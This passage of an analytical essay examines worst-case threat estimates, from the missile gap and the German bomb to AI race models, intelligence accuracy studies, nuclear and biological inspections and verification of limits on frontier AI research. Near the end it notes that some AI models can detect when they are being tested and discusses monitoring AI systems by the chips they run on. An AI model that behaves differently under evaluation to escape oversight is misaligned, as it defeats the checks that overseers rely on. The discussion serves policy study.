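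Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction found a similar risk in assessments made before the Iraq war. In a passage quoted by Global Policy Forum, it said that assessments tended to be "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors". Those errors included underestimates that analysts did not want to repeat, so worst-case estimates risked becoming the "prevailing wisdom" after being "shorn of their caveats". The review also found that some assessments gave too little attention to other explanations and applied a different burden of proof to Iraq's declarations.

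Lin reports a similar argument about the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The political scientist Robert Mandel thought worst-case planning had become especially common there because people believed the agencies had underestimated al-Qaeda.

One way to keep the caveats is to give two estimates. Walpole (2000), in *The Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, told a Senate subcommittee that the intelligence agencies' latest report covered both when a country could acquire an intercontinental missile and when it was likely to. Earlier reports had focused on what was likely, while a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld considered only what was possible. The analysts disagreed more about what was likely, because it depended on politics and money as well as engineering. That makes the second estimate harder to produce, but without it a reader can easily mistake the first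 for a forecast.

### Forecasts that were too low

The missile gap became so famous that many people concluded that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter tested this claim in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) by comparing 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviet Union actually deployed.

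| Weapon | Number of forecasts | Forecasts whose high end exceeded the actual number | Average midpoint, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |

The midpoint of the forecast range was too high in only two of the 51 cases. The forecasters had an advantage, because many of the weapons they were predicting already existed or were under construction. Wohlstetter looked only at newly added intercontinental missiles and found that the Soviet Union had built about three times as many as the midpoint forecasts implied.

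The 51 forecasts come from about ten annual statements on the same few weapons, so they are not separate tests, and one mistaken idea about Soviet plans could have spoiled most of them. Wohlstetter thought the mistaken idea was that Soviet leaders shared many Americans' belief that 200 or so missiles were enough to deter an attack. The sample also begins just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the largest overestimate. It still refutes the claim that American officials always assumed too much.

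Wohlstetter suggested that forecasters who have made an embarrassing mistake tend to swing to the opposite one. He argued that the missile gap was a reaction to having underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could test an intercontinental missile. The low forecasts of the 1960s then followed the missile gap, much as British analysts later overcorrected on Iraq. A government that has just been surprised should therefore be wary of its next estimate, whether that estimate is high or low.

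These forecasts also qualify Johnson's remark. Satellite photographs had shown him how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1967, but they could not show its plans, and his own officials were underestimating how many it would build.

Wohlstetter also doubted that exaggerated threats always lead to larger forces. A threat can look so big that responding seems pointless, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, used this argument against building a large missile defence. In the precaution formula, a bigger threat raises the possible loss but may also reduce the share of that loss that a precaution can prevent.

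### When a precaution changes the threat

So far p has been a fixed number that the observer is trying to estimate. But a rival can see some of the observer's precautions and may respond to them. Garthoff thinks American analysts mostly overlooked this. They treated Soviet plans as given and rarely considered that American forces, built partly because of the analysts' own estimates, might influence those plans.

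Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. John Herz described it in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed it in 1978. One state arms itself to be safer, a second state feels threatened and does the same, and both end up less safe. The same thing can happen to a couple who are separating. One of them hires a lawyer just in case, the other hears about it and hires a tougher one, and the first concludes that hiring a lawyer was wise.

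Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. They are especially hard to tell apart in biological research. Soviet officials mistakenly believed that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme, and this belief may have contributed to their own programme.

A planner who ignores the rival's reaction can make things worse with a calculation that looks correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival will build a weapon that would cause us a loss of 100, and that arming ourselves costs 1 and would halve that loss. If the 10% is fixed, arming reduces the average loss from 10 to 6. But if arming raises the chance to 40%, the average loss rises to 21. If the rival then builds the weapon, the planner will probably feel vindicated.

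This makes the events after the missile gap hard to interpret. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The Soviet Union stayed at 209 from 1963 to 1965, then built many more, reaching 1,450 in 1971. These dates fit two accounts. The Air Force could say that it had been right but five years early, while others could say that the Soviet Union was catching up with an American force built to counter a Soviet force that did not exist.

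### The German bomb

The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb had better reasons than people who believed in the missile gap. Germans had been the first to split a heavy atom, and nobody wanted Hitler to have a monopoly on the weapon. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and it grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

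Germany's leaders had already decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. There was therefore no German bomb for the Manhattan Project to deter. But the project brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, and Soviet spies stole secrets from it that helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949.

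The precaution formula supports the scientists' original decision. The possible loss was so large that even a small chance of a German bomb would have justified heavy spending. Belfield, who considers the race a mistake, agrees that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. One reader went further and thought Belfield's essay suffered from hindsight, because a Nazi bomb was still a real possibility in 1942.

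The decision is harder to defend by the end of 1944, when it had become fairly clear that Germany had no bomb on the way. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, decided he no longer had a reason to be there and left. No other scientist resigned for that reason. The war with Japan gave the government another motive to continue, but many of the scientists had joined because of Germany. A planning assumption needs a review date, or people may keep acting on it after the evidence has changed.

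Better information would also have been valuable earlier. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, and p is 20%. Someone who could find out the truth first would pay only one time in five, an average of 2 instead of 10, so the information would be worth up to 8. This assumes the answer arrives in time. In 1942 American scientists had no quick way to get one, and a year's delay could have been disastrous if they had guessed wrong.

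### A possible gap in AI

Belfield worries that AI researchers will repeat the mistake. They might become convinced that a dangerous rival has more than a 10% chance of building artificial general intelligence first, and support a crash programme to get there sooner. Belfield thinks the most likely version is an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. If the rival turned out not to be racing, the programme would mainly have given everyone less time to make the technology safe.

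Belfield first advises checking that there is a race. Signs of one could include leading researchers who stop publishing, large purchases of chips, and government spending. The chip counts described earlier are one such check.

He also advises people to be suspicious of secrecy, because it can keep a mistake from being corrected. The 1961 estimate that ended the missile gap was classified above Top Secret, so most people who believed in the gap could not read it. According to Ellsberg, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why he was leaving.

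The Bulletin cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who points out that a country can also fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily trying to match it. Nikita Khrushchev similarly bluffed about missiles in the 1950s, when he boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages".

A reader named Stefan objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that support the same lesson and mentioned the opposite kind only briefly. For example, the United States expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not try to show which error is more common. Wohlstetter's figures are a good reason to take the objection seriously.

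Germany had decided not to race, whereas AI companies release competing models every few months. In the companies' case, people are more likely to be wrong about how close their rivals are than about whether they are racing.

### What rivals do when they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of AI competition in which knowing each other's progress can make competitors race harder rather than calm down.

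Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins, so a team can get ahead by skimping on safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

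When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, which is completely safe. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because if it were more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, worked out from the model's formulas.

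| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Total ignorance is the safest in every row. Whether hiding capabilities from rivals also helps depends on μ and the level of enmity. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is also weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks if their capabilities are close. As μ rises, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than closely matched pairs do, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. Public knowledge is safer when enmity and μ are both low.

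The model leaves no room for luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add some, using a number m for how decisive a lead is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Luck matters less as m rises. A team that leads by 0.5 after subtracting safety has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6. In the plotted example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. A team gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more, and teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete.

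In these models, knowing a rival's progress raises the risk mainly when the rivals are hostile, a small lead almost guarantees victory, and they discover that they are nearly level. Nobody has measured m or e for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose two historical cases to illustrate their model's results, so the cases don't test the model. Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 and did not set off a race.

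*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe choices brought more money and faster progress but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which suggests that a competitor who learns it is losing may not give up. However, the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could affect everyone.

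### Trust and delay

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Each firm would rather stop if the other stops too, but suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never will. If that suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster, even if both were willing to stop, so assuming the worst about a rival can cause the race a firm fears. If the suspicion is weak, two willing firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of suspicion, either outcome is possible.

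Seeing what the other firm is doing usually helps. If each takes too long to notice that the other has stopped, racing can sustain itself indefinitely, because a firm that stops loses ground and gets nothing in return. But when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can backfire. Each firm is then tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, and neither goes first. Detection has to become even faster before stopping makes sense again.

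*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a related model of the delay between building a capability and releasing it. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds, which makes it harder to keep both firms to a slow pace. The unreleased models described in the previous section would make a slow pace harder to maintain even if no company were using them to break an agreement, because each company would know that its rivals could.

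Being open about danger can speed up a race between laboratories. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after it has evidence that the capability exists. The warning helps people defend themselves, but it also reveals the laboratory's progress to a competitor, who may speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. A laboratory that publishes no warnings may have found nothing dangerous, or it may be far ahead. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel for some warnings can make each warning less likely to set off a race.

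## How often the inference has been right, and what inspection adds

People remember the missile gap and the German bomb because the fears behind them were mistaken, so such famous cases can't show how often these fears are right. Finding that out requires collecting many estimates, including the dull ones, and scoring them all by the same rule. Wohlstetter did this for Soviet missiles and bombers. Others have done it for nuclear and biological weapons programmes, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

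### Nuclear estimates

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher in nuclear security, compared how accurately American, British, and West and East German intelligence tracked other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he reports that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He calls the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 a major exception.

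Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, cites earlier studies which found that nuclear forecasts by American agencies tended to be overestimates, with some underestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on failures to predict nuclear programmes, calls the American record uneven.

Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) explains its scoring in detail, so we can look there for the source of the disagreement. Miller took seven National Intelligence Estimates, the joint reports of the American intelligence agencies, from 1957 to 1966, and picked out every judgment about whether a country intended, or would come to intend, to get nuclear weapons. He set aside 54 that were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might", which left 199. He counted a judgment as correct if the analysts gave something better than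 even odds and it happened in the period they specified, usually ten years, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it didn't happen.

Close to 80% of the judgments were correct, but this average combines two very different periods. The numbers in the table are calculated from percentages in Miller's online appendix.

| Date of estimate | Judgments | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
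|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 21 (49%) | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 135 (87%) | 8 | 13 |

In 1957 and 1958, predicting every time that the country would not seek the bomb would have been right 58% of the time, more often than the analysts were. Most of their mistakes were false alarms. From 1960 they were far more accurate, and their mistakes were more often misses than false alarms. The studies therefore conflict partly because they cover different dates. A study that includes the late 1950s will find a great deal of overprediction, while Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio comes from data that start after the overprediction had stopped.

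The studies may also disagree because they score different things. Estimating what a country has now should be easier than predicting what it will want in ten years. In his study of assessments of India and Argentina, Bollfrass found that analysts usually described present capabilities accurately and had much more trouble with a programme's future direction. Miller tested part of this explanation by comparing judgments about present and future intentions. Judgments about the future were about nine percentage points less likely to be correct and five or six points more likely to be false positives, but chance might explain both differences. The decade mattered much more, with judgments from the 1960s about 40 points more likely to be correct than those from the 1950s. Miller's test leaves out capabilities, though, and these may account for much of the higher success rate that Bollfrass found.

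Some of the disagreement remains, since Miller's figures for the 1960s give 13 false negatives to 8 false positives, far from ten to one. Bollfrass covered more decades and agencies, but the Good Authority article doesn't give the number of estimates or the scoring rule, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

Whether an estimate counts as right can depend on the rule used to judge it. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India set off its first nuclear explosion five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, but a minister who relied on it would have been badly surprised. American analysts had made the opposite mistake in October 1964, when they wrote that India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970. India did not have such an arsenal for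 another two decades.

### Why the early forecasts were too high

In the 1950s, American analysts wrongly predicted, at least twice for each country, that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany would seek nuclear weapons. All seven were industrial countries that could plausibly have built a bomb, so the premise that they were able to was easy to support. To judge whether they wanted one, analysts had to understand their politics. By the 1960s, the analysts were writing about West Germany's fear of the Soviet reaction and its domestic opposition to nuclear weapons, and their forecasts for all seven countries had improved.

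Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. He doubts that new spy satellites explain the improvement, because when they began work in 1959 they photographed China, India and Israel, not the European allies for which the forecasts improved. Nor had the analysts become vaguer, since the share of judgments that could not be scored was slightly larger in the 1950s than later. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, accuracy rose by about 70 points for countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958 and by 14 for the rest. Closer attention may have helped, although the early estimates for the target countries had been especially poor and so had more room to improve.

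Argentina hid a nuclear facility that was probably not part of a weapons programme. In 1978 it began work on a secret plant to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Only about a dozen people knew of the whole project. Argentina also refused to join the main treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and resisted inspections. The American, British and West German assessments that Bollfrass examined did not mention the plant before Argentina announced it in November 1983, though the CIA later claimed to have known about it since 1981.

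Argentina never built a bomb. Bollfrass thinks it probably never intended to, although historians still dispute this, and that the plant was likely meant to make fuel for naval vessels. An observer who assumed the worst would have been right to suspect a secret plant but probably wrong about its purpose. The analysts missed the plant but judged Argentina's intentions fairly well.

### Biological programmes

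Biological weapons are harder to count than nuclear ones because no equivalent of a nuclear test can settle whether a country has them. For *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* (2017), Seth Carus collected experts' lists of suspected countries and examined the sources behind them. He concluded that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a programme at some point. According to a summary of the article, 18 of the suspected countries never had one.

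If experts had suspected all 18, 44% of these 41 countries were false positives. The share would be higher if some of the "possible" programmes also never existed. It can't be used as the error rate of a typical accusation, because it counts countries equally, whether one expert listed them once or several governments accused them for decades.

Even when experts were right that a country had a programme, the worst case was rarely true. Carus (2018) says in *Biological Weapons*, a set of slides for a talk, that only two of around two dozen state programmes are known to have had sophisticated weapons that could cover a large area and cause mass casualties or extensive economic harm. Most of the others were small and short-lived, and developed limited weapons for purposes such as sabotage and assassination.

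The American government's own count went up and then down. Officials said that four countries had offensive biological programmes in 1972, ten in 1989, 12 in 1997 and 13 in July 2001. Leitenberg found good reason to remove four countries, which would lower the total by almost a third:

- South Africa had ended its programme by 1995.
- Iraq had disbanded its programme in the 1990s, under pressure from inspectors.
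- Libya had never had a programme. John Bolton said in November 2002 that it did, and that it might be able to produce small quantities of biological agents. About a year later, American and British teams working in Libya found that it had only intended to acquire equipment and develop the capability.
- The government withdrew its charge against Cuba in 2004.

Only Libya is a clear false positive. The suspicions about South Africa and Iraq had once been correct but were out of date, and the government no longer thought it could support the charge against Cuba. Officials never identified the two countries they added in 1997, so outsiders can't check the whole list. With hindsight, Carus found that as many as eight programmes may have been active in 1990, the highest number in the century. American officials had counted ten a year earlier.

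Countries can stay on such a list for a long time. In August 2005 the State Department still included Libya and Cuba among eight countries in its report on compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Its evidence against various countries included work on "advanced biotechnology techniques" and buildings that could easily hide a weapons programme. Leitenberg objects that the same evidence would count against every NATO ally, and most of all against the United States.

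Estimates of how many countries had chemical weapons had a similar problem. In 1990 the analyst Brad Roberts wrote that the world was entering the decade with "upward of two dozen chemically armed states". A year earlier, the head of the American arms control agency had told the Senate that only five or six countries besides the United States and the Soviet Union had stockpiles. The figures may differ partly because some people counted a country as armed if it had the capability to make the weapons. Leitenberg points out that American officials have never explained what they mean by a biological "capability", which could be anything from a drug industry to a dedicated weapons laboratory.

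### How officials judge probabilities

Intelligence estimates pass through many hands, so their errors don't show how individual officials think. To study individual thinking, Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), they made 63,130 estimates of the chance that statements about world affairs were true. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

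The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their estimates were further off at the high end, which suggests they were too ready to believe false statements.

Friedman tested this with pairs of opposite questions. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

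This bias towards false positives favours whatever the question proposes. An official asked "Is this laboratory making weapons?" will tend to overestimate the probability slightly, as will one asked "Is this laboratory harmless?" Questions about hidden research usually name the worst case, so the bias usually makes the worst case seem more probable. The effect is modest. An excess of ten points over two questions is five points each, which would raise a 20% suspicion to 25%.

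Overconfidence does more damage. When officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also gave each person a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false), so lower scores are better. The average was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 somebody would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

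Some officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't. This was a real improvement for so little effort, but they would still have done better by answering 50% every time.

Friedman also recommends comparing several explanations instead of estimating the probability of only one. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. An analyst who had to divide 100% probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses would have had to consider the evidence for rockets too.

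These were quick survey answers, and officials would presumably take more care over a real decision. Professional analysts can instead be underconfident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found too little confidence in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. The survey is therefore better evidence about a minister's first reaction to a rumour than about a finished intelligence report.

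### Applying the rates to AI

None of these rates can be applied directly to secret AI projects, because a success rate depends on how common the activity is as well as on the analysts' skill. In Miller's figures for 1960–66, American analysts recognised 43 of the 56 cases in which a country turned towards nuclear weapons, and raised a false alarm in 8 of the 100 cases in which it didn't. Their predictions that a country would seek weapons were therefore right 84% of the time.

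Now suppose equally skilled analysts assess 1,000 AI projects, 20 of which involve something forbidden. They would identify about 15 of the 20 and wrongly accuse about 78 of the other 980, so only 16% of their accusations would be correct.

They would probably be less skilled as well. Intelligence agencies had decades to learn what a nuclear programme looks like, and such a programme needs special materials and large plants. A forecast about a country's nuclear plans could be useful for ten years, while one about an AI model may be out of date in months. Nuclear analysts were judging what a government wanted, but the question about an AI company is often different, because its model may do something nobody there intended.

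Undiscovered programmes distort all the counts. Suppose analysts clear 100 countries of having a secret programme, and historians later find programmes in five of them. The analysts appear to have been right about 95% of the countries, but if historians find only half of all secret programmes, ten of the countries had one and the true figure is 90%. A correct accusation can also count as a false positive because nobody ever found the programme. Both errors make worst-case assumptions look less accurate than they are.

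The distortion is probably greater for biological weapons, since Carus notes that small programmes were hard to discover and that many became known only after they had ended. But secrecy can also make the count of real programmes too high. A country that never had one may be unable to prove it, so a weak accusation can keep it in the "possibly" group indefinitely.

### Nuclear inspections

Inspectors can raise the detection probability, and Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates tended to be better for countries under stricter inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He suggests that secret weapons work is harder to hide when inspectors are present, even if they only check the accounts of declared plants. The pattern could also arise because countries with nothing to hide may be more willing to accept strict inspections and may be easier to judge correctly.

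His study of India and Argentina provides more direct evidence that inspections helped. British and American analysts used details from IAEA inspections in their assessments. IAEA officials were also the first foreigners known to have seen inside Argentina's enrichment plant after its existence became public.

Inspection agreements can also give analysts false confidence. British, American and West German intelligence assumed that India would not use material from foreign-supplied nuclear facilities in an explosion, because India had accepted restrictions on those facilities. But India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. India had said openly that it did not think such a test would break the agreement, so the analysts had some warning that their assumption was wrong.

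Under the standard system, which dates from the early 1970s, a country tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the plants and use surveillance equipment between visits. Baker reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these inspections.

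The same inspections repeatedly missed sites that countries had not declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the standard inspection system. The system was not designed to find such sites, and the IAEA had little power to investigate them. A clean report on a declared reactor was therefore good evidence about that reactor but very weak evidence about the rest of the country.

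After inspectors failed to notice how close Iraq had come to a bomb, governments agreed on a stronger arrangement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it report more of their nuclear activities, and the IAEA can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Baker found no known case in which this system had seriously failed. But it has barely been tested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while under it. Inspectors there found traces of processed uranium at three sites that Iran had not declared.

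The IAEA is also slow to conclude that a country has no secret sites. In 2021, 132 countries had both the standard agreement and the Additional Protocol, and the agency was still evaluating 60 of them. An unfinished evaluation is not a sign of guilt, since nearly half the countries that had accepted the strictest inspections were in that position.

### Checking a country's past

Inspectors can also ask whether a country that gives up its weapons has declared everything it made. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them and announced this in 1993. It gave the IAEA a history of the programme and a list of the people who had worked on it, and let inspectors visit any relevant place.

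Inspectors used operating records to recalculate how much highly enriched uranium, the material in the weapons, South Africa's enrichment plant had made each day. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the total matched South Africa's declaration to within 25 kilograms, or roughly 5%. This was the same kind of material balance that UNSCOM attempted in Iraq, but South Africa had kept its records and was willing to explain them.

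A similar percentage leaves much more material in doubt in a larger programme. Nine American reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made 76.4 tons of plutonium. The best method of checking such a figure from the reactors themselves has an error of about 2%, or 1.5 tons. Inspectors could be more accurate than they were in South Africa and still be unable to account for about 60 times as much material by weight.

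Searching directly for the missing material would be difficult. The National Academies note that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, and that their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres. They consider a leak from someone who knows about the stock to be the surest way to find it.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors can seldom visit every declared site, so they may choose some at random. Suppose there are N sites, k of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n. If they always recognise a violation when they see one, the chance that they find at least one is:

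1 − C(N−k, n)/C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. C(N−k, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites that all obey the rules. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that inspectors see only sites that obey the rules.

If five of 100 laboratories are breaking the rules and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have a 68% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one laboratory is breaking the rules, the chance is 20%. To have a 95% chance, they would need to visit 45 laboratories if five were breaking the rules and 95 if only one was. Random visits are therefore much better for detecting widespread cheating than for finding a single offender.

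The silence formula also applies to this result. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 20% chance that five of the laboratories were cheating and an 80% chance that none were. If inspectors visit 20 laboratories and find nothing, the 20% should fall to about 7%.

Repeating the visits raises the chance of reaching an offender. If inspectors choose a new random 20 each year, a single offender who carries on for five years has a 67% chance of being visited at least once. Three American–Russian missile treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, according to Baker.

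Inspectors may also visit a guilty site and notice nothing wrong. If they recognise a violation only half the time, the 68% in the example falls to 41%. The formula also covers only declared sites, so if the five guilty laboratories were never declared, inspectors who visit all 100 on the list will find no violations.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The protocol would have required the convention's members to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

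American officials argued that the checks would not catch countries that cheated and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. They also worried that if forbidden activities were defined and dangerous organisms listed, a country could claim that anything left out was allowed. The Convention's ban avoids this problem because it depends on purpose, but purpose is harder to inspect than uranium, which an inspector can weigh and compare with a declaration.

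Weak inspections would still be some use. If an inspection had a 20% chance of exposing a secret programme and found nothing, a 20% suspicion would fall to about 17%. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether such a small change justified the inspections. A government that mistook the clean result for proof of innocence could end up worse informed than before.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 biological facilities are doing weapons work, and that inspectors recognise half of the guilty ones but also wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent ones. They would correctly suspect five facilities and wrongly suspect about 50. A workable system would therefore need a second stage to clear innocent laboratories without exposing their secrets. UNSCOM saw through Iraq's cover story in 1995, but the Security Council had given it far greater powers than countries are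 likely to accept voluntarily.

For now, members are supposed to exchange information every year about matters such as their defensive research and past weapons programmes. They agreed to begin in 1987, but nobody checks the answers. Leitenberg reports that Iran sent nothing until 1998 and then left out the forms on defensive research and past programmes. In 2002 it declared that it had no offensive or defensive programme but had carried out "some defensive studies", which a country could have written whether or not it was hiding a weapons programme.

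In December 2022 the members set up a working group to consider verification and other ways to strengthen the Convention, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. They were still discussing verification in August 2026, according to NTI. A country can invite visitors to show that its laboratories are harmless, as Cuba did, but the Convention provides no inspectors whose findings other members have agreed to accept.

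### Limits on AI research

Governments have not agreed to restrict AI research, but some researchers are already studying how to verify such an agreement. Baker thought that verifying rules on large AI training runs could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control, provided that governments prepared well in advance. That conclusion applies to training that needs thousands of specialised chips, but much of the research that makes such training more effective needs far fewer.

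*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 measures that governments might use to verify such restrictions. It starts from a proposed agreement, which Aaron Scher helped to draft, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence.

| What the measures cover | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
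| Organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, records that inspectors can request |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what models are working on |
| Spread of models, methods and data | 3 | Better security for models that could do AI research |

Scher marks five of the 28 as useful but not really verification, such as leaders announcing that secret research is a serious offence. Of the remaining 23, only seven are meant to uncover secret projects. Most of the others work only if inspectors already know where the researchers or chips are. A future AI agreement could therefore repeat the weakness of the early nuclear inspections, which were thorough at declared sites but rare elsewhere.

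Inspectors could learn a great deal at declared companies. They might work there full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. METR's temporary access to Anthropic was a voluntary, much more limited version of this. An AI system could also search a company's code for forbidden research and report only what it found, so human inspectors would not have to read trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that the system worked properly.

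Small secret projects are much harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s use about as much electricity as an electric shower, so searching for suspicious buildings would be almost useless.

Scher's most promising answer is for inspectors to monitor every large cluster of chips and examine each training run there for undeclared methods. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and a successful idea is most valuable in a large training run. A secret laboratory might find a better method unnoticed, but it could not easily use that method on a monitored cluster. This check would not detect a project that also had a large secret cluster.

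Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared chips and methods don't explain. An unexplained jump would resemble the gap in a material balance and have the same weakness. Nobody can yet accurately predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats an unexpected result as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

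Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best for finding secret projects. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so governments would at least know whom to interview. They could also reward informants, as an American programme for reporting financial fraud has done, paying out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors might have the right to search a suspected site at short notice, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no country has ever requested such a search under that treaty.

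Much of this depends on secret projects needing people. If AI did most of the research, there would be hardly anyone to interview or to blow the whistle. Scher points out that intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when applied to AI systems than to people, but inspectors can monitor an AI system only if they know which chips it is running on.
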